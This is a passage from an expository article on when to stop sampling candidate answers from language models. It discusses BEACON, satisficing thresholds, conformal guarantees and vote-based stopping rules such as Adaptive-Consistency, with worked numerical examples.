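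Unlike a sampler given the distribution in advance, BEACON continues sampling more readily early in its budget than late, because it can use what it learns only if it has draws left.

Language models sometimes produce a terrible answer among good ones, which the normal model handles badly. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, a very low score makes very high scores look more likely too. If the third score in the first illustration were −0.5 instead of 0.91, the estimated gain from another draw would rise from 0.005 to 0.47. Wan and colleagues reduce the problem by replacing any new score in the lowest 1% of the expected range with the mean before updating the estimates. Their algorithm does this only from the fourth candidate on, so a bad score among the first three still has its full effect. Kalayci's group avoids the problem more directly by fitting only the upper half of the scores.

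Wan and colleagues tested the method on three mathematics benchmarks and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4. The table gives their results with one of the two reward models they used, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They list the smallest language model as a 3-billion-parameter Llama in their table but as an 8-billion-parameter one in their text.

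| Language model and task | One answer | Best-of-32 | BEACON | BEACON's average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, mathematics accuracy | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics accuracy | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini, mathematics accuracy | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2, AlpacaEval win rate | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval win rate | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
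| Grok-3-Mini, AlpacaEval win rate | 82.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

BEACON keeps most of the gain from best-of-32 with far fewer samples, though it loses 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points in every row. The paper also lists a "value" for each method, defined as the score minus a penalty for sampling. These figures are hard to use because a single answer from the Llama model has a score of −1.15 but a value of −0.40, and subtracting a penalty can't raise a number unless the two columns use different scales.

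### What "up to 80%" compares

The main claim for BEACON is that it reduces sampling by up to 80% compared with always drawing 32 samples, while maintaining quality. But if each sample takes so much compute that stopping after five or six is right, a sensible developer would not have chosen to draw 32 every time.

How much a stopping rule reduces sampling depends on the fixed budget it is compared with. Suppose scores follow a known normal distribution and each sample carries a penalty of 0.1 standard deviations. The optimal stopping rule then draws 5.5 samples on average, which is 83% fewer than a fixed budget of 32 but only 9% fewer than the best fixed budget, 6. The rule's main advantage is that it returns a better candidate, on average 1.45 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.27 for best-of-6. A fixed budget would need about 9 samples to match that quality.

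Jacobson and colleagues show that even when the distribution is known, any rule that draws one candidate at a time needs an average of at least (n + 1)/2 draws to match the average percentile of best-of-n. Such a rule can therefore save at most slightly less than half the samples, or 48% against best-of-32.

On mathematics, Qwen used 6.5 samples instead of 32, an 80% reduction. By this limit, a stopping rule averaging 6.5 draws can at most match the average percentile of best-of-12. Cutting the number of samples from 32 to 12 lowers the percentile slightly and requires no stopping rule. Early stopping could therefore account for at most the reduction from 12 samples to 6.5, a saving of 46%.

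Percentiles slightly understate BEACON's performance because they ignore the size of the differences between candidates. When all the candidates for a prompt are nearly equal, stopping after three lowers the percentile a lot but barely lowers quality. BEACON can also use the samples it saves on these prompts for prompts whose candidates vary more. The main comparison doesn't include best-of-6 or best-of-12, so it is unclear how much this adds. The profit test by Kalayci and colleagues shows smaller gains but is better evidence for stopping early, because its baseline is the best fixed n.

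BEACON starts every prompt with the same uninformative prior, although a developer who has run thousands of prompts knows a good deal about what scores to expect. LAND, a method that Oostermeijer and Jones presented at a machine-translation conference in 2026, uses that knowledge. According to Jacobson and colleagues, it fits a mixture of score distributions to a set of calibration prompts, then stops sampling when the expected improvement from another response falls below a threshold. The developer sets this threshold so that the average number of samples meets a target.

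### When to give up

Prior experience matters most when no candidate has succeeded yet. If a verifier has rejected the first three programs, all three scores are 0, with no spread, so the normal model would predict that every candidate scores 0. BEACON therefore also supports a model for pass/fail results, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

Let a success be worth 1 and a draw cost 0.02. Suppose the sampler has no idea how hard the prompt is and considers every success chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. Failures make low chances more plausible, and after n of them the estimated chance that the next draw succeeds is

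1/(n + 2).

After n failures the estimate is 1/(n + 2), so it starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one failure and 1/12 after ten. Another draw is worthwhile as long as the estimate is above 0.02, the cost of a draw. After 47 failures the estimate is 1/49, which is just high enough to continue. After 48 it is 1/50, so another draw has no expected net gain and the sampler should stop. (The earlier example with two kinds of prompt also ended after 48 failures, by coincidence.) Looking one draw ahead is enough here because each failure lowers the estimate and a success ends the search.

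Under these assumptions, the sampler succeeds on 98% of prompts, draws 4.5 candidates on average and achieves a net value of 0.890. If each prompt's success chance were known in advance, the net value would be 0.902. Not knowing it therefore lowers the net value by only 0.012, provided the prior correctly describes the whole collection of prompts.

A wrong prior can do much more harm. Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors. A beta prior with parameters a and b is equivalent to having seen a successes and b failures before the first draw. After n real failures and no real successes, the estimated chance of success on the next draw is a/(a + b + n). The uniform prior has a = b = 1. The table also includes a prior under which some prompts have no chance of success.

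| Belief about the prompts | Estimated chance on the first draw | Stop after |
|---|---|---|
| Most are of middling difficulty (a = b = 2) | 50% | 96 failures |
| All success chances equally likely | 50% | 48 failures |
| Most are very easy or very hard (a = b = 1/2) | 50% | 24 failures |
| A quarter are impossible, the rest as in the second row | 37.5% | 10 failures |

The first three rows are the same for the first draw but differ by a factor of four in how long to keep sampling. That length depends on how many prompts are nearly hopeless, because those are the ones that remain after a run of failures. The average success rate, which developers usually have, isn't enough to determine it.

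Some tasks are impossible. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an estimated 10–40% of the problems in another benchmark, built from open mathematical problems, are unsolvable in the required form. Their own benchmark removes most of this risk by letting a system either prove or disprove each conjecture. They note that a conjecture could still be independent of the axioms of the proof checker Lean, in which case neither a proof nor a disproof exists.

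### A fixed limit on 68 open problems

That benchmark contains 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Each system gets one attempt per problem. Each attempt is a long session with many steps, not a single candidate, and it ends when Lean accepts a proof or the system reaches the limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. Only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved one for $218 and another for $247, and all its other attempts ran out of budget. Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems.

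| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the first two problems cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more. More attempts with a $300 limit would probably have solved only the same two problems again. Solving the other three required a higher limit on each attempt.

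The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so each of the three additional solutions cost about $70,000, including the cost of failed attempts. Epoch AI considered the extra attempts worth reporting because any solution to one of these problems is of mathematical interest. A developer who valued a solution at $20,000 would have done better to stop after the first run.

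The failures also show why the prior should come from similar problems. Epoch AI made two to five attempts on most of the unsolved problems, and all 172 attempts failed. Under a uniform prior for each problem, the estimated chance of success on the next attempt would still be between 1/7 and 1/4, which implies at least five solutions from one more attempt at each. The results across problems suggest a prior much closer to the last row of the earlier table, with a few problems that this model solves every time and many that it almost never solves.

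Even so, "almost never" applies to one model at one level of spending. Epoch AI's benchmark web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month. A run of failures is a reason to stop sampling from the same model at the same budget. When a stronger model arrives, the sampler should start a new estimate.

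## Satisficing and the good-enough threshold

Every rule so far compares the gain from another draw with the resources it uses. Many developers can't convert those resources into units of quality, but they can say what they would accept, such as a program that passes its tests. A sampler can then return the first candidate that meets that standard.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon set out this way of choosing in 1955. A year later, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, he named it satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

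### Simon's rule

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected to the economists' theory of choice because it requires a payoff for every outcome, a complete ranking of those payoffs and, in one version, a probability for each outcome. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complicated.

His simplest replacement has only two payoffs, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call this boundary the aspiration level. The seller considers offers as they come and takes the first satisfactory one.

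The rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, even though $25,000 is better. Simon answered that a seller who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next never has to choose between the two. He added that when extra money brings less and less satisfaction, classing offers only as acceptable or unacceptable may be a close enough approximation. If several offers arrive together, the seller takes the highest. Similarly, a sampler that uses satisficing to decide when to stop can still return the better of two acceptable candidates from the same batch.

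The aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a searcher who keeps failing eventually lowers the standard enough to stop. Simon wrote that a searcher can instead keep the standard and look for new kinds of options. A language-model developer might do this by rewriting the prompt or trying a larger model.

### Two origins for a threshold

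A satisficer and a sampler with a reservation value both stop at the first score above a threshold. The reservation value depends on the compute each draw uses and the distribution of scores. The satisficer's threshold, called an aspiration level, can come from a customer's requirement, habit, or what worked last time.

Simon drew the same contrast. He wrote that psychologists would set a house seller's boundary at the aspiration level, while economists would set it at the price where the seller is indifferent between selling and not selling. His appendix derives the economists' boundary for a seller who can't return to earlier offers. It works backwards from the last day, the same method used for a sampler without recall. This requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price.

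Any aspiration level that some candidates exceed is the reservation value for some cost. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a level of a is optimal when a draw costs (1 − a)²/2, so a developer who insists on 0.9 is acting as if each draw cost 0.005. If the true cost is different, the sampler loses

(a − t)² / (2(1 − a)),

where t is the true reservation value. The table shows what happens when a developer keeps the level at 0.9 while the cost changes.

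| Cost per draw | Reservation value, which is also the best net value | Net value of always requiring 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.986 | 0.949 |
| 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| 0.005 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.02 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 0.08 | 0.600 | 0.150 |

When each draw takes little compute, setting the threshold too low loses a little quality. But when each draw takes a lot of compute, a threshold that is too high can use up nearly all the value of the search, because the sampler still makes ten draws on average.

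A change in the distribution can be as harmful. Suppose each draw reduces the net value by 0.005 and the scores for one prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 0.92. A sampler that stops only at a score of 0.9 or higher then needs 46 draws on average and achieves a net value of 0.68, compared with 0.82 for the best rule. If no candidate can score above 0.89, the sampler never stops.

Adjusting the aspiration level with experience can eliminate the error. Suppose a sampler handles many prompts that all have uniform scores, and each draw subtracts 0.005 from the net value. After each large group of searches, the sampler resets its aspiration level to the group's average net value. If it starts at 0.5, the first group's accepted outputs score 0.75 on average, and subtracting 0.01 for the draws makes the next level 0.74. The level then rises to 0.851, 0.892 and 0.8997, and settles at 0.9, the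 reservation value.

This works for other distributions too. The average net value of stopping at level a is

a + (E[max(V − a, 0)] − c) / P(V ≥ a).

The fraction is positive when a is below the reservation value, negative when a is above it, and zero when they are equal. A level that starts too low therefore rises toward the reservation value, and one that starts too high first falls to it or below. The sampler doesn't need to estimate the distribution, but it does need the cost and enough similar prompts for a reliable average.

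### Does calculation have to stop somewhere?

A common argument for satisficing starts from the fact that working out what is best takes effort, so a thorough maximizer must also decide how much calculation is worthwhile. That decision is another optimization problem that requires calculation, and the same question arises again at the next level. This regress has no natural end, so at some point the chooser must use a method without having shown that it is the best one.

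That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't show that the stopping threshold is where a developer should give up calculating. In the uniform example with a cost of 0.005, a developer who misjudges the cost by a factor of two in either direction loses only 0.006 per search. Correcting the error with further calculation can't gain more than that, which is slightly more than the cost of one draw. The regress continues in principle, but the steps after the first can gain almost nothing.

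The first step, calculating the reservation value, also takes far less computation than generating a candidate. Kalayci and colleagues calculate the value numerically by dividing the range of scores into about 5,000 intervals, and one processor core can complete the calculation more than 100 times per second.

The argument for satisficing is much stronger when the best choice is hard to calculate. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 legal variations. In the two positions he tried, he could reduce the number to fewer than 100 by looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position rather than for the best move. Repeated independent sampling from a known distribution doesn't require such a large search, because one equation gives the threshold.

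### What ignorance justifies

Simon relied more on the organism's ignorance than on the regress. His central argument was that "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs", and he thought it usually didn't know the distribution either. It needs both to calculate an optimal threshold.

But a sampler can learn the distribution from its draws, as BEACON and the rules from Kalayci's group do. Not knowing the distribution is also a poor reason to choose a fixed aspiration level, because the developer can't tell whether any candidate will reach it. It does justify a moving level, but a sampler with a moving level is already learning from its draws in a simple way.

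The cost is harder to learn, because sampling doesn't show how much money a small improvement in quality is worth to the person who asked. An aspiration level may be easier to state, and a developer can then check it with the formula for the implied cost. For example, requiring a candidate in the top 1% makes sense only if a draw is worth making for an average gain of 0.005 percentile points. A developer who thinks that gain is too small to justify a draw should lower the requirement.

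### When better stops mattering

Another argument is that quality above some level has no value. If a form is filled in correctly, for example, filling it in more elegantly gains nothing, so the first acceptable candidate is as good as any other.

A maximizer who measures value correctly would also stop there. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, each draw reduces net value by 0.005, and any score above 0.8 is worth exactly 0.8. The reservation value is then 0.776, slightly below 0.8, because another draw after a candidate at 0.78 has an expected gain of less than 0.005. A satisficer who insists on 0.8 loses only 0.001 in expected net value. Satisficing works well here because value is flat above 0.8, and no special theory of rationality is needed to explain it.

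Whether value becomes flat must be determined for each task. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment on harmlessness. The researchers generated 20 responses to each prompt with Zephyr-7B-β, a small open language model, and scored them with a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. They sorted the responses into six equal score ranges and had GPT-4 judge which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless.

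The researchers conclude that a score of −12 is enough and that maximizing the score is unnecessary. However, GPT-4 still judged up to one in ten accepted responses harmful. If those responses could do serious harm, a developer might well draw more samples to find a safer one.

### The wine that always improves

The philosopher John Pollock devised a case in which maximizing is impossible. An immortal person owns a bottle of EverBetter wine, which improves every day without limit. No day is the best day to open it, because the wine would be better if she waited one more day. But if she always waits, she never drinks it, which is the worst outcome.

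A sampler would have no best stopping threshold if draws were free, time were unlimited and scores had no maximum. If scores are exponentially distributed with mean m, stopping at the first score above a gives an average score of a + m. Raising a by one point therefore always adds one point to the average, but a sampler that never stops gets nothing. The equation for the reservation value has no solution when the cost per draw is zero.

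The earlier arguments for satisficing don't apply here, because the wine's owner can know exactly how it will improve, calculate for as long as she likes, and value every improvement. But to drink the wine at all, she must choose a day that she knows is not the best. If only maximizing is rational, every choice open to her is irrational, whereas satisficing at least allows her to act.

She turns down a free improvement whichever day she picks, so a critic can't use that as a reason to reject one day in particular. The difficulty for satisficing is that the case provides no aspiration level. A wine that has improved for a week and one that has improved for a century can both count as good enough, and the reason for preferring one standard must come from something else, such as the dinner she wants the wine for.

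Changing either of two assumptions makes the problem much less serious. If draws are free but scores are uniform between 0 and 1, there is still no best threshold, because any threshold below 1 can be raised and a threshold of 1 is never reached. But a threshold of 0.99 gives an average score of 0.995, so a higher threshold can add at most 0.005.

If each draw subtracts any positive amount from the final score, a best stopping rule exists again, even for scores without a maximum. For exponential scores with a mean of 0.5, the reservation value is 2.30 when the deduction is 0.005 per draw and 6.56 when it is one millionth. Every call to a language model uses some computation, so a deduction always applies in practice, and Pollock's case supports satisficing only in principle.

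### The first candidate that passes

A verifier provides a ready-made aspiration level. Simon observed that a chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. A sampler that returns the first program to pass its tests likewise stops without checking whether other programs would pass.

Satisficing and maximizing recommend the same action as long as a pass is likely enough to make another draw worth the compute. They differ when nothing passes, because a maximizing rule can stop once further draws aren't worth the compute, while a satisficing rule with a fixed standard needs a separate limit.

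Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, give a formula that can set this limit when every candidate has the same known chance p of being acceptable. All of the first k candidates fail with probability (1 − p)^k. To keep that probability at or below ε, the sampler needs

k = log ε / log(1 − p),

rounded up. For a 95% chance of at least one success, it needs 5 draws if p is 50%, 14 if p is 20%, and 149 if p is 2%.

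A verifier makes most of these draws unnecessary. With p at 2% and a limit of 149, a sampler that stops at the first candidate to pass draws 48 on average. Without a verifier, it would have to draw all 149, and someone would still have to find the good one among them. Quach and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume that p is known, and their main method does not require this assumption.

Stopping at the first program that passes the tests also treats all passing programs as equal, although one may be faster or easier to maintain. If those differences matter, passing is only a minimum requirement, and the decision to keep sampling must depend on a score that compares the passing programs. Wrong programs can also pass, but that is a separate problem of imperfect scores.

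### A target for each prompt

Reward-model scores have no natural pass mark, because their scale varies from prompt to prompt. Kalayci and colleagues handle this with a variant of their algorithm for developers who struggle to state a cost. The developer chooses a target acceptance rate between 0 and 1, and the sampler stops when the best candidate so far reaches that target.

The acceptance rate is the value that their main algorithm gives a candidate by comparing its score with the benchmark b, the estimated 99th percentile for that prompt. To reach a target of τ, a candidate needs a score of at least

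b − log((2 − τ)/τ).

With a target of 0.9, the sampler accepts any candidate within 0.20 points of the benchmark. A target of 0.75 widens that margin to 0.51 points, and a target of 1 requires a candidate to reach the benchmark. The variant uses a higher estimate of the benchmark than the main algorithm does, because a low estimate would make the best candidate look better than it is and end the search too soon.

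The threshold therefore comes partly from a stated standard and partly from the distribution. It adjusts to each prompt, much as Simon's aspiration level adjusts to experience, so the sampler doesn't keep searching for a score that the model can't produce. But the sampler will also accept a bad answer if the others are worse. If every answer to a medical question is dangerous, for example, it will still accept one in the top 1%. A developer who needs a minimum standard of safety would have to add an absolute threshold and allow the system to return no answer.

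Kalayci and colleagues tested targets from 0.60 to 1. For each combination of prompt, language model and target, they recorded the algorithm's average acceptance rate and number of samples. They found the fixed n that reached the same acceptance rate on the same prompt. At targets of 0.75 and above, the algorithm used 15% to 35% fewer samples than the matching fixed n, with the largest reductions at the highest targets.

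As in the group's profit test, the fixed n had the advantage of being chosen with hindsight, this time separately for each prompt, so the practical saving could be larger. Jacobson and colleagues proved a limit of slightly under half for percentiles, which suggests that savings of up to 35% are already substantial. Success again means a high reward-model score.

### Thresholds on several scores

People often want an answer to be good in several respects that have no common unit. Simon gave the example of comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. His rule was to set an aspiration level for each and accept an option only if it meets them all, which avoids deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

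SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, uses thresholds for all the scores except one, which it maximizes. For example, it can seek the most helpful response subject to a minimum level of harmlessness. Unlike a stopping rule, it acts while the model is writing a single response. For each new token, it follows these steps:

1. Take ten candidate tokens from a baseline model.
2. For each token, estimate the final score on every criterion by generating continuations and scoring them.
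3. Calculate a weight for each criterion that has a threshold. The weight is zero if the response is already likely to meet that threshold comfortably, and larger if it isn't.
4. Multiply each token's baseline probability by e raised to the weighted sum of its estimated scores, divided by a constant that limits departures from the baseline. Rescale the results to add up to 1, and draw the next token from them.

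Finding the exact weights for every token would take too long, so the method uses an approximation that a formula can solve directly.

The thresholds apply only to averages. If a token leads to a harmlessness score of −4 half the time and −20 the other half, its average of −12 meets a threshold of −12, even though half the responses fall below it. Simon's rule would reject those responses. A developer who needs every response to meet the threshold would still have to check the finished text.

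The researchers compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding, which maximizes a weighted combination of the scores. GPT-4 judged each method's responses against those of a baseline model, and the researchers measured the share that won or tied. They set SITAlign's thresholds so that this share would be 50% on the constrained criterion.

| Maximized score | Score with a threshold | Language model |
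|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Zephyr-7B-β |
| Helpfulness | Humor | MPT-7B-Chat |
| Summary quality | Faithfulness to the source | Minotaur-7B |

SITAlign did better than multi-objective decoding on the maximized score in all three tests, but worse on the scores that had thresholds. Its advantage in helpfulness was 22.3% with the harmlessness threshold and about 10% with the humor threshold.

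One would expect these results from two methods that balance helpfulness and harmlessness differently. Both methods use a weighted sum of scores, but SITAlign calculates the weights from the thresholds, while multi-objective decoding requires the developer to choose them. With different weights, multi-objective decoding might have struck a balance similar to SITAlign's. SITAlign's practical advantage is that a developer may find it easier to set a minimum level of harmlessness than to decide how many points of helpfulness one point of harmlessness is worth.

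A 50% share of wins and ties is also a low standard for harmlessness, because GPT-4 judged the other half of the responses worse than the baseline's. When the researchers raised the threshold, harmlessness improved at first and then leveled off, while helpfulness fell. They take the leveling off as support for satisficing, but it could also mean that the method could do no better with ten candidate tokens.

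### A threshold with a guarantee

None of these thresholds gives a known probability that the returned answer is acceptable. In 2023, Quach and colleagues provided a statistical guarantee by adapting conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past examples to construct sets likely to contain a correct answer. Their system returns a set of candidates, and the guarantee is that this set usually contains at least one acceptable answer.

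The method sets thresholds for quality, similarity, and confidence. After each draw, the system discards the new candidate if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise it adds the candidate, and it stops when a confidence score for the whole set reaches its threshold. The confidence score can be the number of candidates, their highest estimated quality, or the sum of their estimated qualities. In the experiments, the system also stopped after 20 samples.

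To choose the thresholds, the developer needs a calibration set of prompts for which some procedure can determine whether an answer is acceptable. The developer tries many combinations of thresholds and counts how often each produces a set with no acceptable answer. A low count could be luck, so each combination has to pass a statistical test.

Suppose the developer will tolerate a failure rate of 10%. If the true rate were 10%, a calibration set of 100 prompts would have four or fewer failures 2.4% of the time and five or fewer 5.8% of the time. To keep the risk of wrongly accepting a single combination below 5%, the developer can allow at most four failures. With 1,000 prompts, the developer could allow about 84 failures, or 8.4%, so more calibration data permits less strict thresholds.

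Testing many combinations creates more chances for a bad one to pass by luck. The method corrects for this, so that the chance of approving any bad combination is at most δ. From those that pass, it chooses one that keeps the sets small and avoids unnecessary samples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration prompts, the set for a new prompt contains an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − ε. If no combination passes, the method provides no guarantee.

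Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. A trivia answer counted as acceptable only if it matched a reference exactly. An X-ray report had to agree with a radiologist's report on all 14 labels that a separate program extracted from each. On average, failure rates stayed at or below the target in all three tasks. For trivia questions, averaged over the range of targets, the confidence scores based on estimated quality produced sets less than half the size of those produced by counting samples. For the longer texts, counting gave sets of competitive size, but using the highest estimated quality generally wasted fewer samples.

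The guarantee covers an average over prompts that resemble the calibration set, so a failure rate of 10% could mean no failures on the easier half and 20% on the harder half. No choice of thresholds can reduce the failure rate to 10% if 15% of prompts have no acceptable candidate among the first 20. Someone also still has to choose from the set, so the method suits a radiologist reviewing draft reports better than a chatbot that must give one reply.

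### From sets to single answers

Later conformal methods focused on single answers, dividing each into claims and removing those with low confidence scores. They used calibration to limit how often a false claim remained. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, point out that this can leave an answer incomplete or incoherent. For example, removing one step from a mathematical solution may leave the next without support.

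Their alternative keeps the answer whole and calibrates a threshold for accepting it. Another language model gives each claim a confidence rating, assuming the earlier claims are correct, and the answer's score is the product of these ratings. Three claims rated 0.9 give a score of 0.73, and ten give 0.35, so a longer answer needs higher ratings for its claims to reach the same threshold. The system then samples from the original model's distribution, restricted to answers that reach the threshold.

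Drawing answers until one passes, a form of satisficing, would produce this distribution. To handle prompts on which nothing passes, Emmenegger and colleagues add a small fixed probability β that a draw is an abstention, which always counts as acceptable. With β at 5%, the system abstains on 21% of runs if 20% of the model's answers reach the threshold, and on 84% if only 1% do. The system abstains more often on harder prompts without estimating their difficulty.

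Abstaining never counts as an error, so a system that always abstained would satisfy the guarantee. Its usefulness therefore has to be measured separately. Emmenegger and colleagues report that, in tests on writing biographies and solving mathematics problems, their method gave more useful answers than one that filters claims, with the same statistical guarantee.

### Asking whether another try would help

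All these methods evaluate the candidates already drawn. *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (Manvi, Singh and Ermon, 2024) instead has the language model predict whether starting again would produce a better response. The model needs no separate reward model to do this, and it can make the prediction before it has finished writing. The system draws another sample only when the prediction favors it.

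With an average of 1.2 samples per prompt, this method achieved 74% of the improvement from using 16, so at least 80% of prompts received only one sample. By the limit of Jacobson and colleagues, a rule needs an average of at least 1.5 draws to match even best-of-2 in average percentile, which this method can't do with 1.2. Most of the gain must therefore come from identifying the few prompts where another sample helps substantially.

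Suppose, as an idealized example, that on 80% of prompts all candidates are equally good or equally bad, and on the other 20% each candidate has a 50% chance of being correct. With a perfect predictor, the model would draw one candidate on the first group and an average of two on the second. It would average 1.2 draws per prompt and get the full benefit of repeated sampling.

If the stopping rule uses only the probability that the current answer is correct, the model will keep trying on prompts it can never solve. The probability that another try would be better is a more useful signal for stopping, because it is low both on those prompts and when the current answer is already correct. Unlike the expected improvement, however, it doesn't account for how much better the next answer would be.

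Manvi and colleagues also adjusted the sampling temperature as they went, so the 74% figure doesn't measure the effect of stopping alone. In a separate test, they abandoned 50% to 75% of samples early in generation, with little loss of quality.

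## Agreement among answers as a signal to stop

Without a verifier or reward model, a sampler can still count matching answers, as self-consistency does with a fixed number of samples. Stopping earlier requires estimating whether the most common answer so far is also the mode of the model's distribution, which is the answer it would give most often over unlimited samples. If seven samples give "42" and two give "36", that is evidence that "42" is the mode, but only indirect evidence that it is correct, because a model's most common answer can be wrong.

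### Calling the vote early

The rule that later work measures itself against is Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced. After each sample, it looks only at the two most common answers. Let a be the leader's votes, b the runner-up's votes, and q the leader's long-run share of the votes that go to either of them. Before any votes, every q between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. After the votes, q follows a beta distribution, and the probability that the leader is really ahead is

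P(q > 1/2) = ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of qᵃ(1 − q)ᵇ dq, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1.

The sampler stops when this probability reaches 0.95, or after 40 samples. If every vote agrees, the formula reduces to 1 − (1/2)^(a+1). Three votes to none give 0.9375, so the sampler continues. Four to none give 0.969, so it stops. Each vote for a rival makes the leader work harder:

| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Lead |
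|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 19 | 9 |

Considering only the two most common answers is a shortcut. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried comparing the most common answer with every other answer seen so far, which performed about the same but took much longer to compute.

They tested the shortcut on 17 datasets with three models of that time. For programming tasks, where two correct programs rarely have the same text, they compared the programs' outputs on a set of test inputs.

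| Task | Samples, fixed budget | Samples, Beta rule | Accuracy, fixed budget | Accuracy, Beta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 13.8 | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| Common sense | 40 | 15.8 | 66.0% | 65.8% |
| Symbolic puzzles | 40 | 13.1 | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Programming | 312.5 | 173.6 | 35.2% | 35.6% |

As with BEACON, comparison with a large fixed number of samples makes the stopping rule look better than it is. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods at the same average number of samples. Adaptive-Consistency was more accurate on every dataset, by up to five percentage points. This second comparison is better evidence that it helps to draw more samples for some prompts than for others.

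### What repeated looks do to the 95%

More than 5% of early stops can be wrong even with the 0.95 threshold. Suppose a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time. The minority answer gets all of the first four votes with probability 0.45⁴, or 4.1%. The rule can already stop at that point, and it checks again after every later vote, so the total chance of stopping on the minority answer can exceed 5%.

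By the 40th vote, the sampler has stopped on the minority answer in 10.9% of searches and on the majority answer in 36.8%. The other 52.2% reach the limit without a decision. So 23% of the early stops are wrong, although the formula gave each of them at least 95% confidence.

A Bayesian would reply that the formula is correct under its assumption that the true splits across prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, 95% confidence would be right on average, however often the sampler checked the votes, because lopsided prompts would make up for close ones. With a 90–10 split, for example, the rule stops on the minority answer only about once in 10,000 searches. But nobody has shown that real prompts are spread this way, and a developer with many close votes gets many more errors than the threshold suggests.

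In the 55–45 example, the Beta rule's stated confidence is badly off, but the rule still saves samples with little practical harm. It uses 27.5 votes on average and returns the minority answer 28.1% of the time. Always taking 40 votes returns that answer 26.5% of the time, with ties broken at random.

### Leaving room for answers not yet seen

Even when the first three answers agree, there may be a popular answer that hasn't come up yet. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) account for this possibility in *Best-of-∞* with a Dirichlet process prior. After n samples, the estimated chance that the next answer is new is α/(α + n), where the developer chooses α. They set α to 0.3, which gives a 9% chance after three samples and 0.7% after 40.

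The name of the method refers to its target, the accuracy that majority voting would reach with infinitely many samples. To approach that accuracy with a finite number, the sampler estimates P, the probability that the current leader is the true mode, by drawing random distributions that fit the votes and counting how often the leader comes out on top. It then computes a Bayes factor, which measures how much the votes have changed the odds that the leader is the mode:

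Bayes factor ≈ s × P/(1 − P),

where s is the number of different answers so far. Sampling stops when the factor reaches a threshold B, or at a maximum number of samples. Three identical answers give P ≈ 0.974 with α = 0.3, and a factor of 37. (In their experiments, Komiyama and colleagues added one to each count so that the search would stop sooner.)

Because the formula multiplies by s, the number of distinct answers seen so far, the sampler stops when P reaches B/(B + s), and the confidence it requires falls as more distinct answers appear. With a threshold B of 100, it requires 99% confidence if only one answer has appeared, but 91% if ten have. This makes sense if the threshold is meant to measure how much has been learned from sampling, since a leader among ten answers started with worse odds. A developer who wants the same confidence on every prompt can set the threshold on P itself.

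Komiyama and colleagues prove that the method returns the true mode with probability 1 in the limit as both B and the maximum number of samples go to infinity. The proof assumes a finite set of possible answers and no tie for first place. It doesn't bound the error at any particular threshold.

### Learning the shape of the vote from earlier prompts

A developer usually has records of how the same model answered similar prompts. These can show how the answers typically split, such as 50% for the most common answer, 20% for the next and small shares for the rest, but not which answer will be most common for a new prompt. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) derives the best stopping rule for a sampler with this knowledge.

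With two possible answers, the rule is to stop at a fixed lead. If the more common answer has a known probability p and the permitted error is δ, the lead must be at least

log((1 − δ)/δ) / log(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up. The table gives the results for an error of at most 5%.

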